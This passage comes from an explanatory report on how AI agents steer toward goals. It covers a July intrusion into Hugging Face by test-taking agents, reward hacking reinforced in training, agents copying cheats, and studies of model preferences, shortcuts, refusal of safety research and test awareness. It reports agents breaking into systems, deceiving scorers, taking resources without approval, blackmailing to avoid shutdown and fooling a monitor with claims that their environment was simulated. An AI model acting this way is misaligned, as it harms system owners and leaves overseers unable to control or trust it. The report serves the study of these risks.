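In the wider search, automated checks picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test a search well. A search that missed a quarter of all incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like.

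A model's reasoning can also cause monitoring software to miss incidents. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A search that relies on an agent's explanation is most likely to miss cases where that explanation is wrong.

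The UK institute noticed its case because one agent sent data through an anonymity network, which set off a general security alert on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity started. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Almost all the detailed cases come from tests, which are also where investigators keep full transcripts and have reason to read them. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That finding is more reassuring if many people were checking, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

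## Finding out who or what set the direction

An agent's target can come from the operator's instructions, from habits that training has strengthened, or from stable preferences of the model's own. The source affects both the danger and the remedy. An operator can quickly rewrite a bad instruction. A habit stays with the model across deployments until the developer trains it away. A model with a stable preference might pursue an outcome that no task called for and resist attempts to change that preference.

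These sources overlap, because training also produces whatever preferences a model has. A habit here means a way of going about tasks, such as looking for a way round every obstacle. A preference is a tendency to favour some outcome across tasks, even when that outcome doesn't help with the task.

Suppose an agent copies an administrator's password while speeding up a program. If the request asked for administrator access, that instruction explains the copying. If it didn't, an assessor can give the same model other tasks. A model with a habit of taking passwords when stuck would ignore them when the work went smoothly. A model that favoured access for its own sake would collect passwords even when they were useless. The developer can also search the training records for similar behaviour that earned a reward, which outsiders usually cannot do.

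### How cheating becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning strengthens everything a model did in the attempts that a grader scored highly, including steps nobody wanted. Because the same network handles every task, rewarding a trick in one task can also strengthen a more general habit, such as searching the whole system whenever a tool is missing.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI looked for such tricks in its training records. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test with inputs but not see. It found a flaw that let it write files to where the original was stored, copied the original and submitted it. The grader gave it a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them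 to take control of the machine, and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

The second agent did what the instruction asked, and OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. Faulty tasks make the problem worse. OpenAI tries to repair them, but it trains at too large a scale to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. When a task can't be, only workarounds can score, so training can reinforce only workarounds.

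OpenAI then used software that reads agents' chains of thought to measure how often they probed their surroundings in ways they weren't allowed to. The rate rose during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July attack. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

These trends show that the behaviour grew during training, but not that the rewarded cheats caused the growth, because a model also finds more things to probe as it becomes more capable. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". Singh and colleagues came closer to a controlled test when they trained a small model to get past blocked routes, but the detours it was trained to take were legitimate. To find out whether rewarded cheating makes a model more likely to break rules elsewhere, a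 developer would have to train two copies of it, one with exploitable tasks and one without.

### Playing to the grader and refusing to give up

OpenAI also found that the agents often reasoned about how the test would score them, which it calls metagaming. This reasoning led to their false belief about the scorer, and that belief kept the attack going.

How the agents tried to hide their cheating is a clue to where the behavior came from. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about altering their transcripts, they always meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also made no effort to disguise their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read their plans there. A model hiding an agenda from people would have had good reason to disguise them. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned not to bother in training,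 because OpenAI tries to avoid scoring chains of thought, but allow that they may have picked this up from the paper describing the test.

The agents' persistence also helped set the direction. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved dominated their message board, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to join it. An agent with an impossible task runs out of legitimate ideas, and if it has not learned to give up, it has only illegitimate ones left to try. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

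In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and harness used in customers' versions. The experiments were preliminary and changed the prompt and harness together. Even so, the tendency depended so much on the setup that it does not look like a fixed aim.

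### Measuring a model's own preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) presents the best-known evidence that models have values of their own. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

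They then tested whether a single ranking could account for all these choices. Their model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 to 50% and 1 to 84%. If two outcomes each have a utility variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with higher average utility 84% of the time when the averages differ by 1, and 60% of the time when they differ by 0.25. If utilities fitted to some of the model's choices also predict the others, the model's preferences are coherent.

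Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, with the model preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. The models also had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices about different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

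Larger models were strongly averse to outcomes that gave an AI power through physical force, but they moderately favoured other kinds of power, and this preference showed no trend with model size. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist change.

### Do the preferences survive rewording?

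A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Forced answers may therefore produce a ranking of outcomes even when the model is largely indifferent between them.

The preferences a model shows can also depend on wording. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared 50 ways of asking a model to choose between names, cities or numbers, and found that the choice of prompt could activate or suppress a preference. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for the order of the options, but averaging over versions of a question can produce a tidy ranking that no single version would. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language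 model preferences* (2026) proposes that the inconsistency is more than noise, and that several rankings fit a model's choices better than one does.

Some preferences hold up when the choice has consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten providers had to carry out whichever task they picked, and all 20 had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This is evidence that some preferences are stable, but favouring one kind of work over another is very different from having plans for the world.

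A sharper test is whether a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the ranking procedure with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the rankings were coherent. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. It was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of its own ranking. A panel of other models judged the entries without seeing which outcome was at stake.

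| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could tell. The last shows that the models did do worse work for a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this result fits a trained aversion better than a private ranking of outcomes.

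A model may also have doubted that any sponsor existed, and the experiment tested one piece of writing rather than a long agent run. It therefore does not rule out preferences that would matter elsewhere, but it shows that a coherent ranking is not enough to infer a motive.

### Looking for instrumental goals in ordinary work

The preference studies mostly ask models what they favour. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) reports what agents did when access, money or continued operation would help with a routine job. Each of its seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that broke the rules. In one, a cloud service was about to run out of budget. The agent could scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to find it among the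 files and tools.

The researchers made eight versions of every task, changing things like how clear the rules were and whether the official route worked. Ten models tried each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the final state of the system instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, each taking it in about 17% of its runs, while the other eight models together took it in 2.2% of theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, though their true rates could still be about 2%. Some versions permitted the shortcut, so not all 86 cases broke a rule.

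Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the standard version. With 210 runs of each version, that is about 33 extra cases. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 points. Among versions that permitted the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 points lower when the shortcut did not help with the task. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

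In the budget task, for example, scaling down left the service 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Agents mostly tried the official route first and took the shortcut when it failed, as we would expect if they had a habit of finishing tasks. An agent that cared about the outcome itself should have become more willing to break the rules when more was at stake. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users. On the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles, a clear rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report being stuck each cut that to 4 of 18.

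A much larger study points to the influence of instructions. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models through 11 simulated workplaces and collected over 600,000 samples. In one workplace, an assistant sorted messages for a chief executive, and one message recommended shutting the assistant down. The researchers varied six features that should matter to a strategic agent, such as whether it was threatened with replacement and whether interfering would work. They also varied six others, including the date, irrelevant filler and instructions about acting independently.

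The strategic and non-strategic features predicted misconduct about equally well, and the strategic ones did not become more important in more capable models. Three of the four largest influences were instructions to pursue a goal, to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and to act independently or consult. The fourth was a conflict between the AI's goal and what people wanted. More capable models seemed more sensitive to that conflict, though they varied a good deal.

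Järviniemi and colleagues also explain why dramatic demonstrations can mislead. Their first scenarios usually produced no misconduct, so they had to adjust them until some appeared. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario containing a shutdown threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. This doesn't show that the model was protecting itself, because the scenario was tuned to that exact set-up and almost any change might have reduced the effect. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tuned their own scenarios on random combinations of features and models.

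### Would a model sabotage safety research?

If models had a stable preference for keeping their values or autonomy, we might expect it to appear when they work on research meant to change those things. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* on GPT-5 and three Claude models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its tasks included producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and choosing software to monitor a model's conduct. In some scenarios, the research was on the assistant itself. Another AI model played the users and made up the results of the assistant's actions.

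Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or with work on their own training. These refusals may reflect some kind of preference. But researchers can see a refusal and give the work to someone else, while sabotage leaves them relying on bad results.

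This is evidence against a hidden agenda in those four models, but all of them date from 2025. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when very confident it wouldn't be caught, or wait for some other trigger. They also couldn't see GPT-5's full chain of thought.

### When the model knows it is a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In one run of the instrumental choices experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Good behaviour in that run is weak evidence of what the model would do if it thought nobody was checking.

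In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first and 26.5% when it could not. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 runs (0.65%). Their tasks were mundane office work, which probably explains much of the difference, but the models and the methods for detecting awareness also differed.

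Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a minimum, because a model can notice a test without saying so. Souly and colleagues therefore also asked models to tell test transcripts from records of the institute's real coding work. On ordinary coding tasks the models did little better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily. This suggests that the simulation was fairly convincing and that models recognised the tests mostly by the kind of task. A model might also suspect a test if a company really assigned it such work, in which case the results would still carry over.

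How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs it believes are real and in none of the runs it suspects are tests. If it suspects 36% of all runs, the measured rate is 3.2%, a modest error. If it suspects 95%, the measured rate is 0.25%, or one case in 400 runs, and a small study would probably find nothing.

Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. The July agents knew they were taking a test, and much of what they did was an attempt to beat its scorer. Claude Mythos 5 carried out its attack on the real internet after concluding that its surroundings were simulated. Making tests more realistic helps with models that behave well only when observed, but not with models that mistake real situations for tests.

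### Agency that nobody designed

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* offers a single explanation for much of this. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes explicit agency from implicit agency. Developers build explicit agency by putting a model in a loop and telling it to continue until the task is done. Implicit agency emerges without anyone designing it. In LawZero's account, a model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals and trying to stay alive. Reinforcement learning then turns this imitation into coherent action by rewarding strategies that succeed.

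LawZero's main real-world example is an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's researchers reported in December 2025 that the agent had opened a hidden connection out of the company's network and used Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero also cites experiments in which models disabled oversight or blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. It concedes that the experiments had contrived elements, and that a Claude model stopped blackmailing when told to put ethical principles first.

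Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes the July case as an agent pursuing its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. On this view, the agents were only trying very hard to finish a task. They broke in and deceived the scorer to get a passing score, and there is no further drive to explain. The agents' stated reasons mostly support this, since the most common one was to learn about the scorer or gain access to it.

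The reply explains less well why agents helped others at the risk of failing their own tasks. OpenAI believes this unauthorised collaboration came from training that rewarded working with other agents. That supports part of LawZero's case, because nobody designed the agents to form such a group, but not the stronger claim that models acquire human drives such as self-preservation. Some of the July agents were willing to end their own runs early to get information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive.

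LawZero also argues that patches cannot reliably suppress a drive that training has built in, and that developers need a different design. It is building such a design, so it has a stake in that conclusion. In several experiments, prompts and reminders greatly reduced misconduct but rarely eliminated it. They also don't remove the underlying tendency, which can resurface when an operator omits them.

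### Which source fits the cases

In most documented cases, people chose the final goal. They asked for passing tests, a captured flag or, in the 2025 campaign that used Claude Code, a successful attack on a chosen victim. Trained habits best explain why agents went beyond what the operators wanted. The evidence for this is strongest in the July 2026 case, because OpenAI found that training had rewarded the same kinds of behaviour. It is weaker in the cases of Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer, where it comes mainly from how the agent behaved.

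The Alibaba incident is the hardest to explain as a step toward an assigned task, since mining cryptocurrency does not obviously help with one. The agent may have carried a goal from one task to another, or the mining may have been an odd by-product of training. Nobody has published a test that would distinguish these explanations, such as checking whether the model still mines when the proceeds are useless to it.

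So far, the evidence is weakest for the explanation that models act on stable preferences of their own. Models rank outcomes coherently, but the rankings depend on the question and did not affect how well the models worked. But the tests would miss a preference that a model acted on only when it was confident of success. An agent can do serious damage without such preferences. The attack on Hugging Face required only an ordinary instruction, a task with no solution, and a model that had learned to keep going.

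## Judging whether many agents push the same way

An AI company may run millions of copies of one model, and whether their effects add up depends on how consistently they push in the same direction. Suppose each of a million conversations moves some total, such as support for a policy, up or down by one unit. If both directions are equally likely and the conversations are independent, most of the pushes cancel, and the total typically changes by about 1,000 units, the square root of the number of conversations. If every conversation pushes upward, the total rises by a million units.

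A slight lean matters when there are many conversations. Suppose each conversation pushes by one unit, 50.5% of them upward and 49.5% downward. The average push is then 0.01 units upward.

| Conversations | Drift from the lean | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Someone who read 100 transcripts would have almost no chance of noticing this lean, although it dominates the total for a million.

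Agents can also move together without any standing lean, for example because they all read the same message. If ρ is the correlation between any two pushes, then:

typical size of the total = √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between conversations (ρ) is only 0.01, a million conversations typically produce a total of about 100,000 units, though nobody could predict the direction. That is 100 times the typical total if the conversations were independent.

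These sums are the same whether or not anything aims at the total. If nothing does, removing the cause of the total should end it, but something that steers toward the total will probably look for another way to reach it.

### Agents copying agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and fixed each one's design and predictions in advance. Every agent received a programming problem from *ImpossibleBench* with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted that code.

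Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 4% of those that saw only honest work did. Two other OpenAI models also cheated more when they could see one accepted cheat: GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's went up from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

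An accepted cheat gives other agents a working method and also suggests that the system approves of it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same but added a note to the record saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Approval therefore explains part of the copying, and the working example probably explains much of the rest.

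Agents sometimes cheated alike without copying each other. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. An assessor who saw only the submitted code could easily have mistaken this for contagion.

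Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one programming problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

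The comparison of 44% with 2% probably overstates the effect of copying. In the first round, 11% of a network's 191 live agents cheated, or about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheats had some other cause. That cause may have been seeing honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did with an empty record. The 2% also seems to be an average that includes the problem on which nobody cheated. Copying is still a likely explanation for the later rise.

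Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record carried no labels, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments. In a Google DeepMind experiment described by Import AI (2026), a newsletter, cheating began unprompted. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and others picked up the trick from a shared library of successful submissions. Some agents protested, also unprompted, but according to Vaid they had no tools to stop the spread.

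Vaid's agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the results suggests that any of them aimed to spread cheating. Their tendency to cheat also weakened when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. An experimenter could test directly for an aim to spread cheating by letting agents pass on a cheat when doing so would set back their own task, then removing the channel and seeing whether they rebuild it.

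The July agents rebuilt their message board, and some deliberately recruited others. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns that contributed to the intrusion. In one case, an agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's system paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

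Such cases may make agents look easier to persuade than they are. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson also cites experiments in which it was easy to stop bad ideas from spreading between agents.

### Teams in which nobody checks

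Agents can also make the same omission without influencing one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

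When Claude Mythos Preview agents wrote programs in teams, the share of cases the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than when the model wrote them alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same model will behave.

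Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The coders tended to stay within their own parts of the program, so the teams less often tested the whole program, noticed the missed patients or tried to fix the problem. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The AI model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which may have affected its labels and therefore this figure. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

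The interventions are stronger evidence. When one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and the manager wrote a safety specification, the sepsis teams returned to roughly the level of a single agent. Peer review and group chat did not reliably do this.

Responsibility can also lapse when agents serve different people. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. One Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

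Each agent had its own user's target, but none was responsible for the group's result. Adding a lead agent improved the results at every team size. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent serving everyone. If the agents had been steering toward the worse outcome, clearer instructions would probably not have fixed it so easily.

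### The same choice at the same moment

Identical agents can get in each other's way even when each makes a sensible choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents received identical prompts and chose between services A and B without seeing one another's choices. They could have completed eight jobs by splitting up. But after learning that a job had succeeded at A, every agent could respond by choosing A, which left B idle. If each had chosen A with a probability of 81%, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. Groups in which all nine chose A did worse than the best random strategy of this kind.

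People seem to vary more than AI agents do. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares how agents and people respond to the same traffic warning. The agents responded alike, which left the whole group worse off, while people had different tendencies and split almost evenly between the roads. In mixed groups with a high share of agents, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. With fewer agents, both averaged about 61.

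Anderson argues that this kind of correlation makes even temporary bad behaviour more dangerous. A piece of text in a shared codebase could influence many agents at once, and evidence that a model has no lasting goals would not rule this out. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to fail in the same way.

But agents running on the same model do not always push the same way. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents had to convert one codebase into different programming languages. They tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to sabotage.

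An assessor could measure ρ by giving many copies the same information and recording how often their choices match beyond what the task requires. The assessor could also test whether the copies aim at a combined result by showing them the running total and shifting it away from where it was heading. Agents with a shared target should change their choices to bring the total back.

### Small leanings across millions of conversations

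A model may also influence people through ordinary conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

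Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

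Small classification errors could greatly change the rarest figures. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so confusing "moderate" with "severe" counted as agreement. If it wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. But the figures for actual harm may be too low, because many users who regret following advice never return to mention it.

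These conversations do not all push beliefs in the same direction. The model most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought. It told some users that they were indeed under surveillance and others that they really were prophets. On any particular question, such pushes may largely cancel out. But they could add up in another way, for example by making people more certain of their own beliefs. Whether the conversations push the same way therefore depends on what the assessor measures.

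Training may favour this behaviour without anyone intending it. Users rated the flagged conversations positively more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. If a model has learned to produce answers that win approval, the distorted beliefs could be a by-product, much as violence was a by-product of Facebook's effort to maximise engagement. Among conversations that users rated, the share flagged also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed.

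Researchers could measure this better by randomly assigning people to different models, or to none, and asking them the same questions at the start and again several weeks later. The average change would show a lean that no single transcript could. Including people who start on opposite sides of a question could also help distinguish steering from flattery. A model that flatters everyone would move the two groups further apart, while a model steering toward a particular opinion would move both groups toward it.

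### Institutions that hand over work

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society without any AI system trying to take it. As AI replaces people in the economy and in culture, both depend less on human participation, so people become less able to keep them in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues expect people to work in teams with AI before agents replace them. If such teams outcompete people working alone but express distorted values, important work could drift away from what people want even at that stage.

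*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of a large outcome that nobody intended. Many people wanted to eat meat, and market forces turned those preferences into factory farming, which many people find repugnant. The essay also suggests how automation could weaken democracy. Elites share power partly because they need workers' cooperation, and they would need it less if machines did the work.

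One objection is that people can give up a task without giving up control. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that a person who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less empowered. If agents faithfully represent the people they work for, those people could keep their influence while doing less. *On the emergence of history's reins* also describes ways AI could strengthen deliberate control, such as improving forecasts or negotiating agreements that people don't have time to negotiate themselves.

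Even faithful agents may not be enough if any organisation that keeps slower human review loses out to its competitors. A government could require every organisation to keep human review, but only if it still responded to people who wanted that rule. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can still correct institutions that no longer need their work.

AI research has unusually detailed measurements of what happens when an institution hands over work to AI. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models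 About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate is 1.9 times the old one, then:

speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This agrees with the figure of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). But the overall rate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and the same calculation then gives only 1.32. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

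The 80% is the least certain part of the calculation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgement properly. Other causes are plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

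Workers' own estimates are consistent with this but less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. An experiment could avoid relying on such impressions, but experiments are becoming harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to join its trial because they did not want to work without AI. Their refusal probably made the measured speed-up too low. It also suggests that people may be reluctant to take work back from AI.

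People at Anthropic set the goal of building better models, and the agents' efforts add up because the company assigns the agents to that goal. METR's estimate shows how fast the work is moving but not who chooses its direction. To find out who does, Anthropic could record how often its staff overrule agents' proposals about what to study and whether those decisions last.

For institutions, an assessor could apply the basic test of steering to people by measuring how much an institution's behaviour changes when its customers, voters or employees change what they want. If it responds as much as it did before, people are still steering, even if agents do most of its tasks. If the response weakens as agents take over more tasks, people are losing influence, whether or not any agent intends it.

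## Comparing what agents can do with what a catastrophe requires

An agent can steer well toward a target without coming close to causing a catastrophe, so an assessor needs to know how much harm would count as one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses two thresholds. The lower is more than $1 trillion of damage caused by AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. The higher is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, an extreme form of loss of control. Harm on either scale would be a catastrophe whether or not the AI was seeking power.

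### The routes to a catastrophe

Agents could escape control, meaning they keep running or gaining access against people's wishes and resist attempts to stop them. Only this route needs agents whose aims conflict with those of the people responsible for them. These aims can be small and temporary. For example, an agent that evades a shutdown just to finish a test has a conflicting aim while the test lasts.

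An agent could also serve an operator who wants to do harm. The operator would supply the target, as the people behind the 2025 espionage campaign did, so the agent would need no aims of its own, only the ability to do the work and a willingness to comply.

An agent could also cause a disaster while pursuing an ordinary goal, for example by disabling a power grid while testing its security. Carlsmith argues that people can contain this kind of harm more easily. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it has no goal of spreading, and an AI system that doesn't seek power won't resist when people step in. This argument is stronger for slow damage than for fast damage, because stopping the agent the next day would not help much if the grid failed in the first hour.

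The July intrusion into Hugging Face had elements of both an accident and an escape. The agents had the ordinary goal of getting a passing score, and they got around people's controls because that seemed useful for reaching it.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's argument is about escape, and it applies to systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

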